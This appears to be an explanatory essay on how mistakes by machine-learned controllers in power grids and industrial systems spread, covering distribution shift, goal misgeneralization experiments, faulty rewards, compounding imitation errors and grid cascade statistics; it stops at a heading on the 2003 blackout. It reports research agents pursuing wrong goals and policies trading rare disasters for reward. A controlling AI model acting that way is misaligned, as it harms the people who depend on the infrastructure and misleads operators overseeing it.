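# How failures of learned controllers spread through power grids, industrial plants and traffic systems

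## What a learned controller is and how infrastructures depend on each other

A learned controller is software that controls part of a physical system, such as an electrical substation, a distillation column or a car, using a rule produced by machine learning. Most automation in power grids, factories and traffic systems still follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. A learned controller's mistakes can spread because these systems are connected. The grid powers water pumps, traffic signals and data centres, communication networks carry the signals that run the grid, and people throughout these systems adjust what they do to what they see. A small error in one controller may die out immediately, or it may grow and appear an hour later in another system whose operators had never heard of that controller.

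### Feedback loops and policies

Nearly every controller runs a feedback loop in which it measures something, decides what to do, acts, and measures again. A household thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. A minute later it reads a temperature that its last action helped to produce. Unlike a wrong forecast, a wrong control action therefore changes the next measurement, which the controller uses to make its next decision.

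Engineers can design the "decide" step in several ways. The oldest is a hand-written rule, such as turning the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. Anyone can read this rule and work out what it will do on a freezing night or with a broken sensor. Factories use rules like this, often written in a notation called ladder logic.

An optimiser works from a model of the plant, which is the engineer's word for whatever the controller controls. For the room, a crude model is

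T(k+1) = T(k) + a·(T_out − T(k)) + b·u(k)

where T(k) is the temperature at step k, T_out the temperature outdoors, u(k) the heating power, a the rate at which heat leaks out and b the strength of the heater. The optimiser searches for the sequence of heating powers over the next few hours that keeps the room near 20 °C at the lowest cost, applies only the first of them, measures again and repeats the search. Engineers call this model predictive control. It goes wrong when the model is wrong, say because somebody has left a window open and the true a is three times the assumed one. But a is a number with a meaning, and an engineer can check it.

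A learned controller has a policy instead: a function u = π_θ(o) that turns an observation o directly into an action u. The θ stands for adjustable numbers, often the millions of weights in a neural network, and training consists of finding good values for them. In imitation learning, the developers collect records of what a skilled operator observed and did, then adjust θ until the policy's actions lie close to the operator's. In reinforcement learning there is no operator to copy. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and after each step t receives a numerical reward r_t. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected value of the sum

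r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

where γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. For the room, the reward could be minus the squared distance from 20 °C, minus the cost of the energy. That is much the same goal as the optimiser's, except that nobody has to give the policy the heat equation.

Developers often combine the two kinds of training. The standard example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the human world champion at Go in 2016. Chen, Fan and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (2024), a review from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, that AlphaGo's policy network first learned from existing data and then improved by playing against itself. A policy for a power grid can be far smaller. In a PNNL research project, the policy controls one simulated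 generator in a network with only two connection points, and it observes only the angle and speed of the generator's rotor. These are useful to observe because the rotor speeds up when the turbine puts in more power than the grid takes out, and slows down when the turbine puts in less.

The thermostat's rule covers every temperature, including ones its author never considered. A learned policy also produces an action for every observation, but training shapes those actions only in the situations it includes. In other situations, the policy may keep running smoothly but do the wrong thing, a failure known as misgeneralization. Finding out why afterwards is also hard. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with partner agencies in the US and six other countries,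 lists longer recovery times as one consequence of this opacity. These problems do not make a learned policy worse on average. People want machine learning in control rooms because it can capture complex, non-linear relationships that hand-written rules miss.

### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

How much harm a bad decision can do depends on whether anything can stop it before it reaches the machinery. Software that only advises produces a forecast, an alarm or a recommendation, and a human operator decides whether to act on it. Software that acts under supervision sends commands itself while a person watches and can overrule it. Software acts alone when nobody can step in before the action takes effect. Supervision depends on having time to intervene as much as on who is assigned to watch, so a person who has two seconds to notice a bad command to a circuit breaker is barely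 supervising. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sets out a finer scale of four modes of oversight and matches them to infrastructure sectors by the complexity of the task, the level of risk and the severity of the consequences.

By far the most common use of AI in these systems is to give advice. In the survey behind L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62% of utilities used AI to forecast energy demand and 53% used it for predictive maintenance and equipment monitoring. The analyst firm Verdantix found in *Market Insight* that real-time autonomous control of grids remained limited. Between advice and autonomous control, according to CISA, some modern local controllers in industry run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. Driverless taxis are the clearest example of software acting on its own, though they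 can send questions to remote staff.

ERCOT, the grid operator that manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, lists its machine-learning tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Those in service predict how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, up to a week ahead. Another tool, for catching errors in market prices, was in development. Reinforcement learning for controlling frequency and voltage, or for restoring power after a blackout, appears only in a table of possible uses across the industry. ERCOT calls its adoption of machine learning slow and attributes this partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do.

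In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that it is being adopted faster than safeguards are developing. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher now because an AI-enabled control system that fails at a utility could cut off power or water, while a model that fails at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert. They also expect AI to gradually replace human labour, leaving people fewer chances to intervene in real time, and they propose remedies to adopt before reversing course becomes too expensive.

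AI can be "essential" even though ERCOT's list of forecasting tools is short, if operators can come to depend on AI that only advises them. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. An operator who has accepted five hundred recommendations in a row still formally decides on the next one, but is unlikely to be an independent check on it. The AI's formal authority therefore probably understates its real authority. On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators began an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, as Walton reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026).

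### Four kinds of dependency

The usual terms for connections between infrastructures come from *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). Rinaldi and colleagues wrote it after the Galaxy 4 communications satellite failed in 1998 and during California's long power crisis, both of which had caused problems well beyond the system that failed. Petit and Lewis (2015) quote their definition of a dependency as a link through which the state of one infrastructure influences the state of another. An interdependency runs in both directions. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and the grid are now interdependent, because grid operators use AI, and AI needs data centres, which need power and water.

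Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguished four kinds of link between infrastructures, and teachers still use their definitions, for example in a Penn State World Campus course on health-care infrastructure.

- **Physical:** one infrastructure needs a material output of another. A coal-fired power station needs the coal that the railway brings, and the railway may need the station's electricity.
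- **Cyber:** the state of an infrastructure depends on information that reaches it over a network. Power grids rely in this way on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the computer systems that collect readings from distant equipment and send commands back.
- **Geographic:** a local event can change the state of several infrastructures because they are close together. A power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge have nothing to do with each other until something damages the bridge.
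- **Logical:** the link works by some other mechanism, typically human decisions. When petrol is cheap, holidaymakers take to the roads and the motorways clog.

One link can belong to several kinds at once. A learned controller for a substation is part of a cyber dependency, since the grid's state depends on the software's output, but a wrong command also changes the electrical flow out of the substation, which is a physical dependency. If operators elsewhere respond by cutting off customers, the next link is a logical dependency.

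Analysts handle logical links worse than any other kind. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complained that the category had become a catch-all for "human factors" and that assessments rarely included it. The omission matters more for learned controllers than for most equipment, because the standard remedy for a doubtful controller is to hand the decision to a person, and relying on that person is a logical dependency.

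### Cascades and common causes

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure makes the next more likely. Suppose three identical power lines run from a power station to a city. Each can carry 100 megawatts, and together they carry 240, so each has a loading (its flow divided by its limit) of 0.8. If a tree falls on one line and disconnects it, the other two now carry 120 megawatts each, a loading of 1.2. Unless somebody quickly reduces the flow, they will disconnect too and the city will lose power.

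In a common-cause failure, several components also fail together, but none of them brings down the others. If the bridge collapses, for example, the power line and the fibre-optic cable both break, but neither break causes the other. The two patterns can look alike in a record of outages, since both can appear as several failures in a short time. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened if the first component had stayed in service. Keeping the first of the three lines in service would save the other two, but keeping the bridge's power line in service would not save the cable.

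Learned controllers can produce either pattern. One controller that wrongly opens a line may start a cascade. If forty substations run the same software and encounter the same unfamiliar weather, all forty may make the same mistake, and repairing one copy will not fix the others. The patterns also combine, since forty simultaneous mistakes can easily start a cascade.

### The N-1 rule and independent protection

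Grid operators guard against cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires a grid of N components to keep working after the loss of any single one. For n identical parallel lines, each with limit c, the total flow may then be at most (n − 1)·c, so each line may carry at most (n − 1)/n of its limit. The three lines above may therefore carry 200 megawatts between them, not 240, which loads each line to about 0.67 of its limit. The remaining third of their capacity is unused in normal operation, so that two lines can carry the full flow if a fallen tree disables the other.

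In real networks, power divides among paths according to their electrical properties and seldom splits evenly, so operators simulate the losses one by one on a computer. A related calculation, security-constrained optimal power flow, identifies the cheapest pattern of generation that would stay within the limits after any failure on a list. ERCOT finds this calculation so slow that it has to restrict the range of cases it studies in real time, and names machine learning as a possible way to speed it up. A learned model used this way would never operate a switch, but a mistake could use up the spare capacity before any line was overloaded, and nobody might notice until the next failure.

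The rule also covers only one loss at a time, followed by a pause in which operators rearrange the flows so that the grid could survive another. It does not generally cover two unrelated losses within a minute, or the collapse of a bridge that carries several lines. A single controller fault can also exceed this limit, because a wrong command sent to six circuit breakers makes the grid lose six components.

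Protective devices back up the controller and work independently of it. A protective relay measures the current in a line and opens a circuit breaker when the current suggests a fault or a dangerous overload, regardless of what the control software has ordered. Chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, with their own sensors, logic and valves, which shut a unit down when pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit. A traffic-signal cabinet typically contains a monitor that switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting directions get green together. Much of the value of these devices is that they usually follow simple fixed logic, so a learned controller's mistake does not in itself cause them to make the same one. This protection depends on their independence from the controller. If a relay and a controller read the same faulty sensor, they can fail together. CISA lists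 the bypassing of safety processes among the significant risks of introducing AI into industrial control.

Even a protective device that works perfectly puts equipment ahead of service, so it can limit local damage while passing the disturbance on. A relay disconnects an overloaded line to save it from damage, which shifts the line's flow onto neighbouring lines. A plant's safety system prevents an explosion by stopping a unit that other units depend on.

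### How likely an error is, and how far it travels

The risk from a learned controller depends on how likely it is to make a local error and how far that error spreads. Suppose one controller errs fifty times a year, and each error cuts off power to ten customers for an hour, for a total of 500 customer-hours of lost power a year. A second controller errs once in ten years, but its error sets off a cascade that causes a million customer-hours of lost power, an average of 100,000 a year. The second controller is 500 times better by error rate, the usual test of a controller, but its expected harm is 200 times greater.

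The chance that a controller makes an error depends on its policy, its training and the conditions it meets, and developers can estimate it by testing the controller on its own. How far the error spreads depends on the surroundings, including how much spare capacity the neighbours have, how the relays respond, and whether an operator is awake and trusts the display. A test on a single simulated substation provides almost no evidence about this spread. Many models of infrastructure risk start with a component that has already failed and calculate what follows, so they don't estimate how likely the failure was.

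Multiplying the two estimates will often give too low an answer. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems built for statistically familiar uncertainty struggle with cascading failures, because cascades go beyond what their training assumed. A cascade that one controller starts therefore exposes every other controller in its path to unfamiliar conditions, where error rates measured on ordinary days no longer apply.

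## How a learned controller fails outside its training conditions

A plant keeps changing after its controller's training ends. Distribution shift is the difference between the training conditions and those in use. Most of it is harmless, and a policy fitted to last summer's electricity demand will usually work this summer. The controller can fail when the plant responds in a new way, when a sensor misreports the plant's state, or when the policy has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It can also fail because the reward left something out, or because its own actions push the system into states that were absent from training.

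### A plant that responds differently

Take a plant with one quantity to control, and let x be its deviation from the target:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), with u(t) = −k·x(t)

Here a is the factor by which a deviation changes in one step without control, b is how strongly the plant responds to the control action u, and k is how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = (a − b·k)·x(t). Each step therefore multiplies the deviation by a − b·k, the loop multiplier. Deviations die out if the multiplier is between −1 and 1 and grow if it is outside that range.

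Suppose a = 1.1, so that a deviation left alone grows by 10% a step, and that training in a simulator with b = 1 has produced k = 0.6. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, so a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If b rises to 4, the multiplier becomes 1.1 − 2.4 = −1.3, and the same deviation becomes −1.3, 1.69, −2.20 and 2.86. After ten steps it is almost 14 times its original size. Each correction is in the right direction but too large, so the controller overshoots and then has a bigger error to correct.

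Power grids change in this way when they become weaker. A solar farm can steady the voltage where it joins the grid by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. How far the voltage moves depends on the impedance (opposition to alternating current) between the farm and the rest of the grid. If four identical parallel lines account for nearly all of that impedance, losing three quadruples it, raising b from 1 to 4.

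The first two line losses give no warning of instability. With one line out, b is 1.33 and the multiplier is 0.3. With two out, b is 2 and the multiplier is −0.1. Both multipliers are closer to zero than the original 0.5, so disturbances die out faster. An engineer who tested the controller with one line out and then two would have seen it improve each time, even though losing a third line makes it unstable.

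Agents that run simulated power grids can be brittle in a similar way. In Malik's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), an agent kept a small grid running for an average of 164 of 200 steps in normal conditions, but only 50 after a forced line outage. Yet it lasted all 200 steps on a much larger grid that it had not trained on. Every other agent Malik tested on the large grid did too, so that test may have been easy. Still, how big a change looks to a person may not show how much it affects the policy.

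### Wrong sensor readings

A controller can also fail when the plant stays the same but the sensor readings are wrong. In the example with b = 1, if the sensor reads x + d, where d is a constant error, the deviation settles at x = −1.2·d. A sensor that reads one unit too high therefore leaves the plant 1.2 units too low, while the display shows a deviation of only −0.2, which gives an operator little reason to step in. If the sensor fails and sends zero, the controller does nothing, and any deviation grows by 10% a step.

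A modest change to a few well-chosen readings can make a neural network with hundreds of inputs choose a different action. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) fed a grid agent false measurements without changing the simulated grid. The agent mostly kept over 90% of its reward and survival time when the false measurements were random, but both fell below 30% when a second learning agent chose the false measurements and their timing. Testing only with random ones would have missed most of this weakness.

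### A goal that only coincided with the right one

In new conditions, a policy may become clumsy. It may also keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent in the video game CoinRun had to run past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It could still dodge obstacles, but it had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin. The reward was correct throughout, giving 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else.

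The agent had a policy network, which chose actions, and a critic network, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, where the coin used to be. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two networks had learned different wrong goals, so engineers can't infer a policy's goal from the critic's estimates alone.

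In a third game, the agent earned points by opening chests, which used up keys. It trained where keys were scarce, and when they were plentiful it kept collecting keys it could never use. A battery controller could plausibly fail in the same way. If it trains on a winter when stored energy is always short, it may learn to keep the battery full instead of using it to cover the evening peak. The battery would then have no room for the midday surplus on a sunny day in May.

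A learned controller can fail simply because it runs for longer than it did in training. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in 25-step episodes to gather apples and pick up shields against monsters. In 200-step episodes, it kept picking up shields after the monsters were gone. Engineers who test a plant controller only in hour-long simulations could miss a similar flaw that appears on its second day in service.

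More recent work has found related failures in robot arms, which are closer to industrial control than games are. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, further trained a robot policy, π0, on two sets of real demonstrations, each pairing a different camera position with a different instruction. When they gave the robot the second set's instruction with the first set's camera position, it carried out the first set's instruction, because its actions depended on the camera position and not on the instruction.

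Xing and colleagues trace this to the way people assemble robot data. The largest open collection holds over a million episodes, but it consists of many smaller sets, each narrow and each unlike the others. For two sets with nothing in common, they measure how far the irrelevant features (such as the viewpoint) give away the relevant ones (such as the task) by

4 / (D + 4)

where D is the total variety inside the two sets, in bits. With no variety the value is 1, and the viewpoint gives away the task completely. With 12 bits it falls to 0.25. Overlap between the sets also weakens the false link. A utility that pooled winter records from one substation with summer records from another would be inviting the same shortcut, however many years of data it had.

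It is hard to predict which shortcut a policy will take. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but theirs mostly followed shape over colour. None of these experiments involved a substation or a chemical plant, where the failure would also be harder to recognise than an agent running past a coin. For example, an operator might mistake a controller that keeps a battery too full for one that was tuned cautiously.

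### Rewards that leave something out

A policy can also maximize its reward and still cause damage. The reward for the heated room in the previous section covered temperature and energy but not wear. A policy could hold the room almost perfectly at 20 °C by switching the heater on and off four hundred times a day, and wear out the switch within months. This can happen without any distribution shift, because the policy behaves the same way in training, where nobody tracks how often the heater switches.

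Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how much reward the policy earns. A policy with a faulty reward scores well on that reward while it misbehaves, whereas a policy that has learned the wrong goal scores badly once conditions change. Logging the reward during operation could therefore reveal a wrong goal, but a controller with a faulty reward would appear to be working well.

A reward function can include a penalty for a dangerous event and still set it too low. Suppose a grid policy earns 1 extra point per step by running lines close to their limits, and loses 1,000 points for an overload. Running close to the limits raises its average reward whenever the chance of an overload is below one in 1,000 per step. At one decision every five minutes, a policy just below that threshold would overload a line about every three and a half days and still score higher in training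 than one that avoided the risk. Raising the penalty makes overloads rarer, but training still maximises an average, so a policy can always score higher by accepting a small enough chance of disaster in return for a steady gain.

### How small errors compound

The controller can also cause the shift. A policy that imitates a human operator learns from the situations the operator encountered. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the operator would never have gone, where it has no examples to follow, so a second mistake becomes more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

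Their result assumes a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and choices that either match the expert's or don't. In the situations that the expert visits, the policy makes a wrong choice with probability e per step. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and take the worst case, in which the policy never recovers from its first mistake and loses 1 on that step and on every later one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the short version of the argument. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e·(1 − e)^(t−1), which is at most e, and it costs T − t + 1. Adding up over all the steps,

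expected loss ≤ e·[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = e·T·(T + 1)/2 ≤ e·T²

The loss can't exceed T, the number of steps in the task. If the chance of a mistake at each step is e = 0.001, the worst case loses an average of about 4.9 steps in a task of 100 and about 368 in a task of 1,000, so a task ten times as long loses 75 times as much. If each mistake affected only one step, the average losses would be 0.1 steps and 1 step.

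The error rate e is measured in the situations the expert gets into, where developers also usually measure accuracy. A policy that agrees with the operator 99.9% of the time on recorded data can have either set of losses, depending on whether the system can recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that if the expert could recover from any single mistake with an extra loss of at most u, the total loss is at most u·T·e, provided that e is now measured in the situations the policy itself gets into. The value of u is small for a room that is a degree too warm and large for a chemical reactor that has shut down and needs a day to restart.

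Their remedy, called DAgger, is to train on those situations. The developers let the half-trained policy act, record the situations it reaches, ask the expert what to do in each, add the answers to the data and train again. On a working plant, the policy's mistakes during this process would have real consequences, so it makes sense to use a simulator.

The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions, such as valve positions and generator outputs. An imitating policy will almost never match the operator's setting exactly, so its errors cannot be measured by counting wrong choices. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with T, even in a plant that settles by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two plants that look identical in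 the expert's records. The corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other, so any policy that imitates the expert well fails on one of them. Similarly, in the one-variable example, k = 0.6 works at b = 1 but fails at b = 4.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the plant may be unstable without control, no method that relies only on the expert's records can rule out this growth in errors. It can be ruled out if the records are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. An excellent operator's records are therefore poor training data in one respect, because someone who rarely lets a process drift leaves few examples of bringing it back. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines two remedies: deliberately collecting data off the usual path, and having the policy commit to several actions at a time.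 Simchowitz and colleagues found that committing to several actions also reduced errors in their own simulations of a stable system.

Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem, because the policy trains on situations that its own actions produce. But those situations come from the simulator, so a policy trained in a simulator with b = 1 gets no data on what its actions do at b = 4. A policy that keeps learning while in service can also change its surroundings as it improves. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for felling trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. Once the agent became good at felling, it cut down all the trees and had nothing left to harvest.

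### What is special to learning

The controller in the one-variable example would oscillate just as badly at b = 4 if an engineer had chosen k = 0.6 by hand. But the engineer would normally have worked out that a − b·k stays between −1 and 1 only while b is between about 0.17 and 3.5. They would have documented that range, perhaps with an instruction to reduce k when lines are out of service.

A neural network has no single k to put into the formula, since its reaction to one reading can depend on all the others. Its developers can look for the limits by changing b in simulation until the policy fails, but only if they think to do so. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because plants get modified and manuals aren't always updated, but the next engineer can still learn from an outdated range which quantity to check.

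Training the policy on varied conditions can widen the stable range. In the example, training with b anywhere from 1 to 4 could produce k = 0.3, which gives multipliers of 0.8 at b = 1 and −0.1 at b = 4, both stable. Control is then slower in normal conditions, with 11% of a disturbance remaining after ten steps, compared with 0.1% before. The stable range becomes 0.33 to 7, so the policy also fails on some weakly responding plants that it could previously stabilize.

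Training on varied conditions works less well when the important variation is rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). If the wrong goal and the right one call for different behaviour in only 1% of training situations, and no situation is worth more than one point, then a policy with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct it. In their three maze games, ordinary randomised training produced the wrong goal until situations that distinguish the two goals made up about 10% of the total in two games and 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough for a great improvement in the game CoinRun. These thresholds may not apply to power grids, but if a utility's records contain one severe storm day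 in 200, such days make up only 0.5% of the data.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that search for situations in which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable result, and train on those more often. Policies trained this way usually learned the right goal from far fewer telling examples, but the methods are not yet reliable. In the game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it misjudged the best achievable result. The methods also can't help if no telling situation comes up and the search can't create one.

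Retraining after a failure exposes the policy to the situation it had not seen, but may not remove what it learned before. Brown and Young trained 96 agents to seek one object and then a second, and tested them in 276 kinds of maze, each containing two objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Where the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new ones. The second stage contained only the new object, so following the old preference never put the agents at a disadvantage. Retraining might work better if it included situations where the old and new goals conflict. A utility that retrains a controller after an incident would need to include such conflicts in the training data and test the new policy in conditions well beyond those of the incident.

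Developers can also have a controller hand over control when conditions look unfamiliar, as robotaxis do when they request confirmation from remote staff. This works only if the controller can detect unfamiliar conditions. At b = 4, the first reading after a disturbance looks the same as it did in training, and the difference shows only in how the plant responds to the correction.

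## How one failure spreads through a power grid

After a controller opens the wrong line or sets the wrong voltage, what happens next depends on the grid's physics and protective relays. Power that has lost one path can shift to other lines and overload them. The disturbance can also spread through voltage, or through frequency when generation and consumption no longer match. Some of these processes take less than a second and others take half an hour, so a person has time to step in only for some of them.

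### Overload

Power takes every available path at once, and operators can't simply choose its route. The linear power-flow equation gives a good approximation of how it divides:

P_i = Σ_j (θ_i − θ_j) / X_ij

P_i is the power entering the grid at node i, such as a substation, with generation counted as positive and consumption as negative. The voltage at each node rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the angle θ_i measures how far ahead node i is in that cycle. X_ij is the reactance of the line between nodes i and j, which is the main part of its opposition to alternating current. Each term in the sum is the flow on one line. Power flows from nodes that are ahead to nodes that are behind, and doubling a line's reactance halves its flow if the difference in angle stays the same.

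Suppose a power station sends 300 megawatts (MW) to a city over three parallel lines with reactances of 1, 1 and 2 and limits of 160, 160 and 100 MW. The lines join the same two nodes, so they have the same angle difference, D. Each line's flow is D divided by its reactance, with D scaled to give megawatts. The flows D, D and D/2 add up to 300 MW when D = 120, so the lines carry 120, 120 and 60 MW, all well within their limits.

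Now a controller opens line 1 by mistake. The flows on the other two lines must still add up to 300 MW, so D + D/2 = 300 and D rises to 200. Line 2 now has to carry 200 MW, 40 MW more than its limit, so its relay disconnects it. Line 3 is left with all 300 MW and disconnects too, and the city loses its supply.

If the operators had first cut the transfer to 240 MW, lines 2 and 3 would have carried 160 and 80 MW and just stayed connected. Adding the two lines' limits gives 260 MW, which overstates the safe transfer because line 2 takes two-thirds of the power. At 250 MW, line 2 would carry 167 MW and disconnect.

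When one line fails, the next to fail may be far away. Suppose six substations, A to F, are joined in a ring by identical lines, and a power station at A sends 200 MW to a city at D. Half flows through B and C, and half through F and E. If the line from A to B is disconnected, the adjacent line from B to C carries nothing, while the line from F to E, on the far side of the ring, carries twice as much as before. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, use a similar small network to show what goes wrong in models that shift a failed node's load to its nearest neighbours.

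An overloaded line's relays determine how long it stays in service. The most common kind, the impedance relay, divides the voltage at the end of the line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio falls. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the relay's three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and acts without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, and acts after a slight delay. Zone 3 reaches much further and acts after one or two seconds, as a backup in case equipment elsewhere fails to act.

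A heavy overload combined with low voltage can produce the same ratio of voltage to current as a distant short circuit, and a zone 3 relay will then disconnect a line that has no fault. If no relay disconnects the overloaded line, the wire heats, expands and sags until it touches something. One Ohio line lasted 20 minutes in 2003 at 160 to 180% of its normal rating. In the three-line example, operators could probably cut the transfer in 20 minutes, but not in two seconds.

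### Voltage and frequency

The linear equation assumes the voltage at every node stays normal, so it can't represent a cascade that spreads through changes in voltage. When voltage falls, a line must carry more current to deliver the same power, which brings its impedance relay closer to acting. Some grids have under-voltage load shedding, which automatically cuts off customers in blocks until the voltage recovers. It typically acts after several seconds at around 89 to 92% of normal voltage. When voltage is too high, relays disconnect generators and transformers, sometimes instantly. If a generator was absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it raises the voltage for its neighbours, whose relays may then act too.

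Frequency, unlike voltage, is nearly the same throughout a connected grid because its large generators turn in step. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, all the generators slow down together. The loss of a large power station therefore affects equipment a thousand kilometres away, even if every line in between has capacity to spare.

North American grids run at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz). Under-frequency load shedding starts to cut off customers at about 59.3 hertz and cuts off more as the frequency falls. The last cut comes just above 57.5 hertz, the point at which relays start disconnecting generators to protect them from damage. Load shedding comes first because a generator that disconnects too early deepens the shortage that load shedding is meant to correct. In a severe shortage, the whole sequence can take only seconds.

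### How many outages follow each one

Engineers can measure how readily outages spread without modelling any of these mechanisms. They treat a cascade as a family tree, in which each outage may have "children" in the next round. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) defines the key quantity, λ, as the average number of children per outage. If λ is below 1, a single initial outage leads on average to a total of

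1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

outages, including itself.

Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, estimated λ from 14 years of records at a large North American utility. They put outages less than an hour apart into the same cascade, and started a new round after any gap of more than a minute. This sorted 10,942 automatic line outages into 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped after the first round. Overall, λ was 0.28, which gives an average total of 1.4 outages for each initial one. It was 0.13 in cascades without bad weather and 0.55 in those with it. The bad-weather figure may overstate the spreading, because a storm can knock out a second line independently of the first, and the method still counts the second outage as caused by the first.

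Very large blackouts become a serious possibility as λ approaches 1. If λ is exactly 1 and the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counting chance events, about 37% of cascades end with the first outage and only about 2% are still going after 100 rounds. But the average number of outages per round, taken over all cascades, is still 1, so the surviving 2% must average about 50 outages each in that round. With λ at 0.28, the average drops below 0.002 after five rounds.

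At λ = 1, cascade sizes in this simple model follow a power law in which a cascade 100 times as large is only about ten times as rare. Above 1, cascades tend either to stop early or to spread across much of the grid. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) suggests that companies may keep their grids near the critical value because they want to rule out the largest blackouts but don't want to pay for much more safety. The measured λ of 0.28 is well below 1, but it is an average over 14 years. λ could be far higher on a hot afternoon with several lines already out.

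The average number of further outages also varies widely with which lines fail first. *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026) simulated wind damage to a grid, using the linear equation and disconnecting every line that became overloaded. The damage led to an average of 8.6 further line outages, but the average was 23.4 when one particular line was among those the wind brought down. A utility that knows only its average λ therefore can't tell which line an untested controller should not operate.

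A learned controller might also cause simultaneous initial outages in separate parts of the network, which relays seldom do. A relay acts on the equipment around it, whereas software that controls a whole region can open two distant lines at once. In the utility's records, when two lines failed together at the start, they usually met at a substation, and only 16% of these pairs were in separate parts of the network. Dobson and colleagues found that initial outages in separate places led to further outages 25% of the time, compared with 16% for connected ones.

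Controllers could also raise λ if outages create conditions absent from their training. Suppose each line outage directly causes an average of 0.28 further outages and 0.5 controller errors (the 0.5 is invented for illustration), and each error opens one more line. Each outage then leads to an average of 0.78 others, and the average total, including the first outage, rises from 1.4 to 4.5. At 0.72 errors per outage, λ reaches its critical value of 1, even though neither the lines nor the controllers alone could sustain a cascade. With more types of component, engineers put the averages in a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue replaces λ.

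Protective relays usually keep a disturbance small in its first minute. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024), in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, studied 19 years of outages on the Bonneville Power Administration's grid in the north-western United States. They found 623 disturbances a year, each consisting of one line or a connected group of lines that failed within the same minute. Only one line failed in 93% of them. In the other 7%, about 44 a year, the grid lost more than the single component that the N-1 rule covers. Each doubling in the number of lines made a disturbance about 17 times rarer. This decline is slower than exponential, so very large disturbances remain possible.

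### North America, August 2003

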